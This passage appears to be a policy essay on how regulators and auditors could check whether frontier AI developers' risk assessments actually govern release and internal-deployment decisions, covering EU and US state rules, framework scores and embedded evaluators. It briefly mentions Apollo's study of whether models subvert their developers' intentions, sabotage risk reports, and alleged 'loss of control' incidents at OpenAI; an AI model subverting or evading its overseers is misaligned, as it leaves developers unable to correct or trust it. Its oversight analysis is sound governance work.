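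Of all these texts, the Code's Commitment 4 comes closest to a duty to act. As reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it commits a signatory to specifying criteria for acceptable risk and determining whether its model meets them. The signatory must then use that determination to decide "whether or not to proceed" with developing, selling or using the model. Under Measure 4.2, it may proceed only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must first make them acceptable, for example by adding safeguards or by restricting, withholding or withdrawing the model.

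This is structured like a rule fixed in advance, and it covers development and use as well as release. For the main risks, the signatory must define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so a future result could in principle stop the company from proceeding. The weakness is that the company largely chooses where each tier begins, whereas a bank cannot alter the capital formula.

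The obligations have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's powers to demand information, gain access to models and order recalls were to follow a year later. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $500 million in revenue could be fined many times more in the EU than for a single violation in California.

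The US federal government has chosen a voluntary arrangement. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor who reports to a board committee could be well placed to check whether risk assessments govern releases, but the accord has no legal force and sets no penalty for a company that ignores its auditor.

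The table sets out the duties under the four texts with some legal effect.

| | Duty to publish or report | Duty to consider | Duty to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Summary of assessments by the time of release | Framework must describe how reviews form part of decisions on release and extensive internal use | Only what the developer's framework promises |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Summary of assessments by the time of release | As in California, but described "in detail" | Only what the developer's framework promises |
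| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2028) | Summary of assessments, plus a redacted audit report each year | As in California | Only what the developer's framework promises, checked by an auditor |
| EU Code of Practice, for signatories | Safety framework and model reports | Signatory must determine whether risks are acceptable | Proceed only if the risks meet the signatory's own criteria |

### Models used only inside the company

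All three state laws cover internal use, but less thoroughly than release. Kwon and Casper compared the EU, California and New York rules and a federal bill as they stood in January 2026, and found several ways internal systems could end up without oversight.

A developer may not know, or may prefer not to know, that a rule applies. California's and New York's laws refer to "extensive" internal use without defining it. Suppose 3,000 employees use a model to tidy up their emails, while five researchers let another copy launch training runs overnight. Judged by the number of users, only the email tool is in extensive use, but the researchers' copy is probably more dangerous. The EU's rules cover a system that a company puts into service for its own use but exempt one developed and used solely for scientific research, and a model that helps build the next model could be described either way.

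An authority also learns only what the company tells it about internal deployment, which produces no user reports, news coverage or independent tests. Kwon and Casper compare this with nuclear power, where the US regulator keeps inspectors on site, and with medicines, whose makers must submit detailed trial plans before they begin testing.

California's developers send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. In New York and Illinois, developers can use a different schedule only if the authority agrees. The summaries are confidential, and the authority doesn't receive the test data behind them.

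A period of internal use as long as the one before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview could begin and end in the three months between two summaries. The authority would then read about the model's internal risks only after the public knew about the model. The California and New York laws also don't define which changes to an internal system call for an earlier report. If a company gave a model the ability to change its code the day after sending a summary, it would be unclear whether the company had to report this before the next one.

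The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would have left a larger gap. It would have let regulators demand code, data and model weights, but enforce the rules only against developers that released their systems externally. A company that used a dangerous model only to speed up its own research would have faced no penalty.

Kwon and Casper found that neither California's nor New York's law provides for independent verification of internal use. Illinois passed its law later, and it requires auditors to check all the framework requirements, including those on internal use. From 2028, an outside auditor will therefore be able to read the internal assessments themselves, though perhaps a year after the decisions they were meant to inform.

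### How firm the frameworks are

The state laws mostly enforce what companies have promised, so the wording of those promises matters. METR counted the policies that contained thresholds and conditions for halting. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded how firm and detailed the commitments were in twelve published frameworks.

The researchers, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, drew up 65 criteria based on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. On each criterion, a company could score from 0% (its framework didn't mention the subject) to 100%. One researcher graded the first three groups, another graded governance, and two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

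"We may consider" scored lower than "we will". The ideal commitment set two conditions in advance, one for the risk and one for the safeguards. For example, a developer might commit that if a model completes half of a set of cyberattack tasks, its safeguards must stop testers in at least 999 of every 1,000 attempts. If the developer can't meet that standard, it pauses development or deployment until it can. This is very close to a rule that makes the assessment govern the decision.

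The two groups of criteria most relevant to decisions are the treatment of risk, which includes specifying safeguards beforehand, and governance, which includes who decides and who can object.

| Company | Overall | Risk treatment | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% | 12% |
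| Microsoft | 18% | 28% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 23% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 8% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 12% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 54% | 54% | 75% |

Stelling and colleagues conclude that the commitments are too vague to predict easily what a company would decide, or to check easily afterwards whether it kept them. Most companies used discretionary phrases for important steps such as pausing development, and often didn't make clear who had the final decision or a veto. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic described a similar post in detail. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

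The last row of the table shows that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median, and 75% on governance. Firmer commitments are therefore feasible, at least on paper, because some competitor has already made each of them.

The overall score does not measure how well a company would do on a use test, because a developer can earn points for explaining which risks it tracks even if no result could stop a release. SaferAI made the benchmark deliberately demanding and expected low scores from a young industry. It graded documents rather than conduct, so a company with careful habits and a thin framework would score badly. This probably explains why Meta came out slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, even though another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42,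 an Abu Dhabi company that finished third.

Still, the wording of a company's framework is the right evidence for whether it has fixed its rules beforehand. If many of the halting conditions that METR counted only commit a company to "consider" a pause, considerably fewer of the frameworks would require one.

Companies can also weaken a rule before anyone can enforce it. Stelling and colleagues give xAI as an example. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on cyber evaluations, and the final framework, published in August, omitted them. The timing doesn't prove that the test results caused the change, but an examiner would want xAI to explain why it removed the thresholds.

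### Rivals and the promise to pause

Stelling and colleagues graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. In version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The earlier pledge depended on what Anthropic's model could do and how good its safeguards were. The new position also depends on how far behind other companies are. If an assessment finds that a model is dangerous and its safeguards are inadequate, Anthropic might pause when its nearest rival is a year behind, but the same finding no longer leads to a pause when the rival is two weeks behind.

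An assessment could still govern the decision under such a rule, but Anthropic would have to define "significant lead" in advance and record its estimate of its lead before it knew the test results. Without a definition, an executive who wants to continue could always call the lead small. An examiner would also have to check the estimate of the lead, which would be difficult because competitors don't announce what they are using internally.

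Anthropic built version 3.0 around its Risk Reports and published roadmaps for its safety work. The company must now publish more, but it gave up part of its duty to act. Departures from the policy still need approval from its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, as GovAI described. This is a real safeguard because neither body runs the product, though managers who want to proceed may make the same argument about competitors to both.

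OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is firmer about what must happen when a model reaches a threshold, since its "High" and "Critical" ratings each come with a stated requirement for safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership decides what to do, including whether to accept the remaining risk, and the board can reverse its decisions.

OpenAI, too, may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

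These conditions are more specific than Anthropic's reference to a significant lead, and an examiner can check for the public acknowledgement. But requiring OpenAI to stay ahead of a competitor doesn't set a minimum standard. If a rival's safeguards stop 90% of harmful requests, OpenAI could in principle lower its own rate from 99% to 95%. If the rival then points to OpenAI and drops to 80%, OpenAI could lower its rate again, provided it still judges the overall risk to be no worse. Stelling and colleagues warn that safeguards could weaken collectively in this way, because several companies measure risk relative to competitors.

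Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are low enough, for a model that reaches what the company calls a critical capability level. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a governance body must find the case adequate before an external launch. The company also extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly accelerate AI research, which goes further than the state laws. Yet DeepMind scored only 12% on governance, and Stelling and colleagues found that it relied heavily on discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". In an earlier 2025 version of the framework, the company warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

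OpenAI's policy is the least settled of the three. Constantin reported a rewrite in August 2026, but OpenAI still used the April 2025 framework to classify Astra in September. The reviews between stages that the company described in November could give assessments more influence, but they only require OpenAI to consider the assessments unless it has also specified which results would stop a model from moving to the next stage.

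Having several documents also creates a legal problem. California penalises a developer for breaking its frontier AI framework, and Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a separate document to address legal requirements. Anthropic's is the Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025, which Stelling and colleagues did not score because the Responsible Scaling Policy was more comprehensive. If a company puts its firmest promises in one policy and presents a vaguer document to the state, it could break a promise without clearly breaking the law. The attorney general might argue that both documents count, because the legal definition of a framework is broad. But Stelling and colleagues note that the law is still unclear about what counts as a violation. An examiner should therefore ask the developer to state in writing, before testing begins, which document binds the people who decide on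 the release.

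## How an examiner would check an AI developer

To tell Alder from Birch, an examiner has to reconstruct a decision the company has already made, mostly from documents its staff wrote for other purposes. The seven proposed steps in the table combine the methods of bank supervisors with those of outsiders who have reviewed AI companies, usually to check whether the companies' claims were true.

| Step | Evidence that the assessment governed | Evidence against | What a cheaper check would miss |
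|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the framework version | The same rule applied from the start of testing to the decision | The rule changed after results came in, with no recorded reason | A reader of the current version alone would miss promises the company has dropped |
| 2. Select the decisions | The company delayed or restricted a model because its rule required it | The company's list leaves out models that only its staff use | A study of public launches would miss every decision to hold a model back |
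| 3. Rebuild the timeline | Results arrived while the company could still change its plans cheaply | The conclusion came before the results | The date on a system card hides the order of events |
| 4. Read minutes and overrides | The committee questioned the evidence and gave reasons for departures | Nobody opened the assessment before the vote | A count of signatures hides whether anyone could have refused |
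| 5. Interview staff | Evaluators and product managers separately describe the same rule | They describe different rules, or the product managers know of none | A written statement from the company hides disagreement |
| 6. Compare estimates | Security plans and forecasts assume the published level of risk | The company prepares for a more dangerous model than it describes | Two versions of one report may share the same omissions |
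| 7. Follow up after release | New evidence of danger led to new restrictions | Safeguards lapsed and nobody reconsidered the release | A single visit misses whatever the staff learned later |

### The rule, before the results

The examiner needs the safety framework as it stood when testing began, which is the standard for the check, and as it stood on the day of the decision, to see whether anything changed. The examiner should read both versions before seeing any results, because someone who already knows that a model scored 55% will struggle to interpret an ambiguous threshold impartially.

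To test how ambiguous the framework was, two members of the examiner's team can separately write down what it required at several possible scores. For Alder, both would write that a score of 55% limits the cyber tools to vetted firms. For Birch, one might write "delay" and the other "release with a warning", because a framework in which results merely "inform" a release allows either. If two careful readers disagree, the company had not set a definite rule. Homewood and colleagues describe a more formal method, in which the reviewer turns the framework into a list of controls and checks whether the company has implemented each one.

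An examiner would need to compare the policy texts themselves, because a company's summary of its changes may leave some out. In its first policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety measures by the time it reached the third. According to Obsolete's *Exclusive: Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company had dropped this promise by May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to trigger the third level. The main version history did not mention the change, although a marked-up copy linked from it did. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had already changed how the levels worked, and that its policy did define capability thresholds for the fourth. An examiner who compared only the versions from just before and just after the Opus 4 tests could therefore have missed the change.

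If a company has more than one framework, the result of an examination can depend on which one the examiner uses. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the company's separate compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, an examiner who relied on that framework would have no rule to apply to models that only staff use.

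### Which decisions to examine

The company shouldn't choose which decisions the examiner checks, because it would offer its most careful ones. A list of public launches isn't enough to find them all either. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three Anthropic models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that METR learned of during a review in 2026. Anthropic had finished training them between July and October and hadn't released any. It must have decided to continue each training run and to let staff use the resulting model, but an examiner working from launch announcements would have missed these decisions.

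Records kept for other purposes, such as the log of large training runs and the permissions that control who can use each model, give the examiner a fuller list of decisions. The examiner should read everything about decisions on training, internal deployment and release, since a company makes few of them. There may be hundreds of smaller changes, such as looser refusal settings or a new tool for an internal model, so a random sample of those is enough. If one in ten of them went ahead without an assessment, a random sample of 30 would include at least one such case about 96% of the time, but this doesn't hold if the company chooses the sample.

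The examiner should look most closely at delayed and abandoned releases, because they are the nearest equivalent to a bank's rejected loan applications. But a company may shelve a model because it is too expensive to run and later say it was being cautious. Before counting a case in the company's favour, the examiner should look for a safety finding dated before the decision and a rule that required a delay after such a finding.

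### Rebuilding the timeline

The timeline lists test results, drafts of the assessment, launch plans and approvals by date. The most reliable records are those that people outside the company also hold, such as an email promising a customer a model by June or an order placed with a cloud provider for launch capacity. The file histories of drafts are the next most reliable, and the date on the finished assessment is weak evidence.

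The examiner then marks the last day on which the company could have changed its plans with little disruption. A result that arrived earlier could easily have influenced the release decision. After that day, a result could still have governed the decision, but only if the company was willing to break promises and lose money. A draft letter to customers explaining a possible delay would be good evidence that it was willing.

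Outside reviewers have already seen some of this material. In March 2026, METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and recorded how its own review had changed between them (METR 2026). For a pilot the year before, Anthropic gave METR a draft of an internal review and the evidence it had used to determine that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed an autonomy threshold. Anthropic later published the internal review alongside METR's. An examiner can use drafts like these to check whether a conclusion changed when the evidence changed.

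The examiner also has to ignore evidence that appeared after the release decision. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the company's evidence for it inadequate. It was persuaded partly by evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own evaluations. That is a sound way to judge whether the model was safe, but an examiner judging whether the assessment governed the release would have to ask what Anthropic's managers relied on at the time.

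### Minutes, overrides and interviews

An examiner learns from the minutes only what a committee chose to record. Document logs can also show who opened the assessment before the vote, and when. The examiner can also look for work the committee sent back, because members who asked for more attempts at a test, knowing that a higher score would delay the launch, were probably prepared to act on the result.

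For each override, the examiner compares the original finding with the revised one and asks who requested the change, who approved it and what they knew. If a company has logged no departures, the examiner can check each decision against the rule the team wrote down at the start, and may find departures that nobody recorded.

The examiner should interview evaluators and product managers separately, because the two groups had different interests in the result. The most useful question is what would have happened if the score had been 80%. At Alder, both groups would describe the delay that the February rule required. At Birch, an evaluator might say she would have argued for a delay, while a product manager might remember only the launch date.

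Staff may not speak freely, though. Homewood and colleagues call this self-censorship and give several reasons for it. Employees may fear retaliation or breaching a confidentiality agreement, or believe that speaking up won't change anything. If they benefit financially from a launch, they share an interest in silence. Evidence that the company knew of a danger and did nothing could also help someone sue it for negligence. The researchers recommend anonymous surveys, private interviews, whistleblower protection and a clear explanation of what confidentiality agreements allow.

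An examiner who uses a survey should ask for the individual answers. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one in the survey behind the company's argument about automated research. METR also thought the sample was too small, and each answer matters more in a small sample.

An examiner can also send the developer written questions. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI answered before the release of GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. Lawyers can polish such answers, but the answers still commit the company to statements that an examiner can later compare with its files.

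### Published and internal estimates

To find a separate internal estimate, the examiner reads documents whose figures staff needed to be right, such as forecasts of the next model's capabilities, security plans and board papers. Before objecting to a gap between that estimate and the one in the risk assessment, the examiner should check that both describe the same model, with the same tools, at the same date.

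The closest public case so far concerns how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. The company has set an early-warning threshold at the point where AI helps it make two years' progress in one. By then, explains Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

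In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which METR had read. The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

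METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

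Both versions put the most likely figure below two, so the internal one is not quite a separate estimate. But Anthropic left its doubt out of the public version, and that doubt matters a great deal when an estimate is this close to a threshold. Nobody could measure the speed-up precisely enough to settle the question. Rodriguez reports that METR's own best guess for October was a factor of about two, with a range from 1.3 to 3.

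An examiner would still need to know what Anthropic's managers did with the estimate. The extra protections were due by the time the company reached a factor of two, so at 1.97 they should have been almost ready. The examiner could check this against the security team's plans and spending over the summer. If the team was hurrying to finish, the private estimate probably affected its work, but if it had barely started, neither version had much influence.

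Comparing the public and private versions of one report takes fairly little work, but the company wrote both knowing that outsiders would read them. A security budget is better evidence because the company wrote it to get work done. A share prospectus can also help, since a company that misleads investors about its risks may have to compensate them. In November 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

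### After the release

Some months after a release, the examiner should return to see whether the safeguards described in the assessment are still running, because they can lapse unnoticed. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, programs that screen a model's conversations for dangerous content. It then raised its rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low".

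Any release decision in those eleven months that relied on full classifier coverage was based on a false assumption. The examiner can't blame managers for ignoring what they didn't know, but can check what they did once they found out. Correcting the rating only improves the record. If assessments govern a company's decisions, its managers will also go back to the affected releases and ask whether the corrected rating would have changed any of them.

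The examiner should also look for restrictions the developer has since dropped. If Alder's model had scored 55%, the company would have limited its cyber tools to vetted firms in June. If everyone had the tools by September, Alder would need to show a new assessment that justified the change.

### How a company could pass falsely

A company that expects an examination can produce the right papers without changing how it makes decisions. When managers choose a launch date and staff then write an assessment to suit it, the earliest drafts will already contain the conclusion. An early conclusion proves little by itself, since people often start from the previous model's report. The examiner should also check how the draft changed after unfavourable results. If the staff added an explanation each time but never reconsidered the recommendation, they were probably defending a decision already made.

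A threshold change shortly before release is easy to date but harder to interpret. Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic has replaced simple definitions of its thresholds with more specific ones. Extra detail can make a vague rule clearer, or it can add conditions that no model is likely to meet. The examiner can apply both wordings to the same test results. If both lead to the same action, the change was harmless in this case. If only the old wording would have restricted the model, the company needs a good reason for the change, preferably one it recorded before seeing the results.

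Some tests are too easy to pass. Suppose a company will release a model if testers cannot get past its safeguards in 20 attempts. Safeguards that fail once in every 100 attempts would pass this test about 82% of the time, and safeguards that fail once in every 20 would still pass 36% of the time. An examiner may find signs in the company's planning documents that it chose the test because it was easy to pass, such as a harder version that it dropped after a poor trial run, or a limit on attempts that nobody can explain. Internal forecasts are useful too, because a test that every evaluator expected the model to pass was unlikely to affect the release.

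A test can also become useless without anyone intending it. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning models did so well that their scores no longer distinguished one level of ability from the next. Someone then has to judge the models' ability without relying on the score, and the examiner should ask who made that judgment and what rule they followed.

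A company with a separate internal estimate of risk may avoid writing it down, but the company still has to act on it. The most likely evidence is a precaution that would make no sense if the published estimate were right. For example, the company might spend heavily on guarding a model whose theft it describes as a minor danger, or forbid its own engineers to connect a model that it tells customers is safe to connect.

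Overrides that all favour release are suspicious only if there are enough of them. If honest overrides were equally likely to go in either direction, three overrides would all favour release one time in eight, and eight would all do so one time in 256. Developers release so few models that the examiner may have to combine overrides from internal deployments, access changes and releases to see a pattern. Exceptions need a different comparison, because a company seldom needs permission to be more cautious than its rule requires. The examiner can instead count how often managers held back a model that had passed its tests.

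### Internal auditors and outside reviewers

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes owning no shares in the company they evaluate. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports Anthropic's other two conditions, sufficient access and freedom to publish. An examiner needs all four, and also a right to see documents the company would prefer to withhold.

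Internal auditors have the best access. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that reports directly to the board and could audit models, the technical systems around them, or governance. Governance includes the checks before a release, the routes for raising concerns and the controls on overrides, so a governance audit would cover most of a use test. Someone would still have to examine the models to find out whether a test could fail.

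Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits as the cheapest and least disruptive kind of audit. They also expect the findings to stay valid longest, because companies change how they make decisions less often than they change their models. That may be optimistic for AI developers, which often amend their policies. They cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so an annual audit would cover roughly three releases, some of them months after they happened. They also consider quarterly and continuous audits, which would interrupt staff more often.

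Independence is difficult for internal auditors because they work for the company and report to a board that may have approved the override they are questioning. Gomez and colleagues favour having a chief audit executive inside the company bring in outside specialists. This mixed team could keep the timeline and override log up to date all year, and an outside examiner could then test its work instead of starting from nothing.

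Among outsiders, no single kind of firm has all the skills. Homewood and colleagues find that the four largest accounting firms know how to review compliance and protect secrets but understand little about frontier AI. Specialists such as METR and Apollo Research have the opposite strengths, and had no experience of compliance reviews when the paper appeared. Law firms are good at interviews, and legal privilege may protect what they learn, although privilege could also keep the findings from the public. The researchers suggest combining firms, and describe three levels of ambition:

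- In a minimalist review, an accounting firm reads material such as published policies and organisation charts. The company says publicly that a review took place and delays nothing because of it.
- In a more ambitious annual review, an evaluation firm joins in, and the reviewers also read internal reports and interview staff. The public learns the overall result.
- In a comprehensive annual review, accountants and technical experts also examine how staff carry out procedures, along with monitoring systems and code. The company publishes a summary and gives key stakeholders the details.

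Birch would pass a minimalist review, since its policy and organisation chart look respectable. The more ambitious version would allow reviewers to take most of the steps up to the interviews, provided the internal reports include launch plans and drafts. They would probably need the technical access of the comprehensive version to recognise a test that could only produce a pass.

The main costs are fees and the time of managers, lawyers and the staff who give interviews. Some of these costs are the same for a small company as for a large one, so a small developer may find a review hard to afford. Homewood and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with the reviewers and doing an internal review first. For a use test, an internal review gives staff a chance to tidy the record, so the company should preserve its drafts, messages and logs before the internal review begins.

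Confidentiality is a reasonable concern. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services found a configuration error during a compliance review and later used it to access data belonging to the bank Capital One. Companies can limit the risk by vetting reviewers, logging the files they open and making them read the most sensitive documents in a secure room. A use test also requires access to fewer technical secrets than most reviews, because the examiner has to know when a test of the model finished and who saw the result, but seldom how the company trained the model.

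Reviewers who want to keep a client may be too lenient, especially if the client also pays them for other work. A supervisor could reduce this pressure by choosing the reviewer and collecting the fee from the company.

### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company and publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, with "employee-like access".

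The negotiations were harder than the pledges suggested. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, in The Indian Express, reports that as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. They feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors, and one proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

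By mid-October, Anthropic had given six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal systems similar to what its own risk teams have. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes two lower tiers of access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

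OpenAI announced its first phase on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the division of work. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for weaknesses in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will help analyse training runs, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers.

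The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. METR's terms come from Infobae and CNA. Apollo's come from Zvi, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
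| Subject | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Four claims about whether models subvert their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI could detect it |
| Talking to staff | Employees may talk as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, with some exceptions | Only pre-approved employees, unless Apollo first involves OpenAI |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons |
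| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

METR could carry out part of a use test at Anthropic, because METR's remit covers the company's practices and it can talk to staff fairly freely. The exemption for legally privileged information could become a problem if managers sent difficult questions about a release through the company's lawyers.

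At OpenAI, the terms would make such a test very difficult, even if Apollo's remit went beyond the behaviour of models. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff might discuss a launch more candidly than in minutes. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. The rule guards against rumours, but an employee who wants to report that a committee ignored a finding may not want Apollo to ask the company about it.

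OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Tomek Korbak, formerly OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise". Korbak was one of three safety employees OpenAI had dismissed. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may make colleagues more reluctant to talk to outsiders.

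Even a reviewer with excellent access may be unable to show the public much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on 11 weeks of work and was separate from the embedded scheme. It included METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster.

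Redactions on this scale are avoidable. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A finding that managers approved a release before the tests finished would give competitors little technical help, so a company would have a weaker case for redacting it.

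METR accepts donations but takes no payment from the companies, though they give it free access to their models. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but METR's dependence on the companies for access is another. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that the companies decide whether to grant access and that METR is far less independent than bank examiners.

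### Government staff

Governments can give their examiners a legal right of entry, but in their early work with AI developers they tested the models rather than how the companies made decisions. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes how US and UK government institutes tested an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024. The model completed 90% of the cyber tasks for non-experts and 36% of those at apprentice level, and testers got it to give some answers that its safeguards should have blocked. To find out whether such results affected the release, the institutes would also have needed Anthropic's launch plans and minutes from whoever approved the release.

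Courts can obtain internal documents, but usually only after something has gone wrong. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging about 80 incidents of "loss of control" and a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. If the case proceeds, the state's lawyers may well read the emails and drafts that an examiner would want, but long after OpenAI made the decisions discussed in them.

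Government examiners with a standing right to these documents could read them while the release could still be delayed. They would probably need help from METR or a similar organisation to judge the tests, since few civil servants have worked on frontier models. These outside evaluators would depend less on the companies' goodwill if the government appointed them and guaranteed their access. In return, the government would have to protect the companies' secrets. It would also need enough staff to keep up with several developers at once.

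## What release decisions of 2025 and 2026 show

The public has to judge a release from company announcements, system cards and news reports, whereas an examiner inside the developer could read the drafts, launch plans and minutes behind it. The public sources can partly answer three of the five questions: whether the assessment came before the decision, whether the developer had already fixed a rule, and whether a different result would have changed what it did. Outsiders can rarely tell whether the decision-makers relied on the evidence the company published, or whether the company recorded any departures from its rule. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) quotes Amodei admitting of Anthropic's long reports on its own models that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

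The table gives rough answers to the first three questions for the four decisions with the most public evidence.

| | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the assessment come first? | Yes, though Anthropic had not finished it | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Had the developer fixed a rule? | Yes, but it relaxed part of the rule eight days earlier | No public rule | Yes for development, but only in general terms for release | It had a "bar", at a level outsiders don't know |
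| Would another result have changed the decision? | The safeguards, yes; the release, unclear | Probably | Work on the model, yes; the release, unclear | Yes, on OpenAI's account |

### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025. Under its policy at the time, every model needed a set of protections called an AI Safety Level (ASL). At ASL-2, Anthropic trained the model to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and defended the weights against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 required defences that would withstand sophisticated attackers, except those working for a state.

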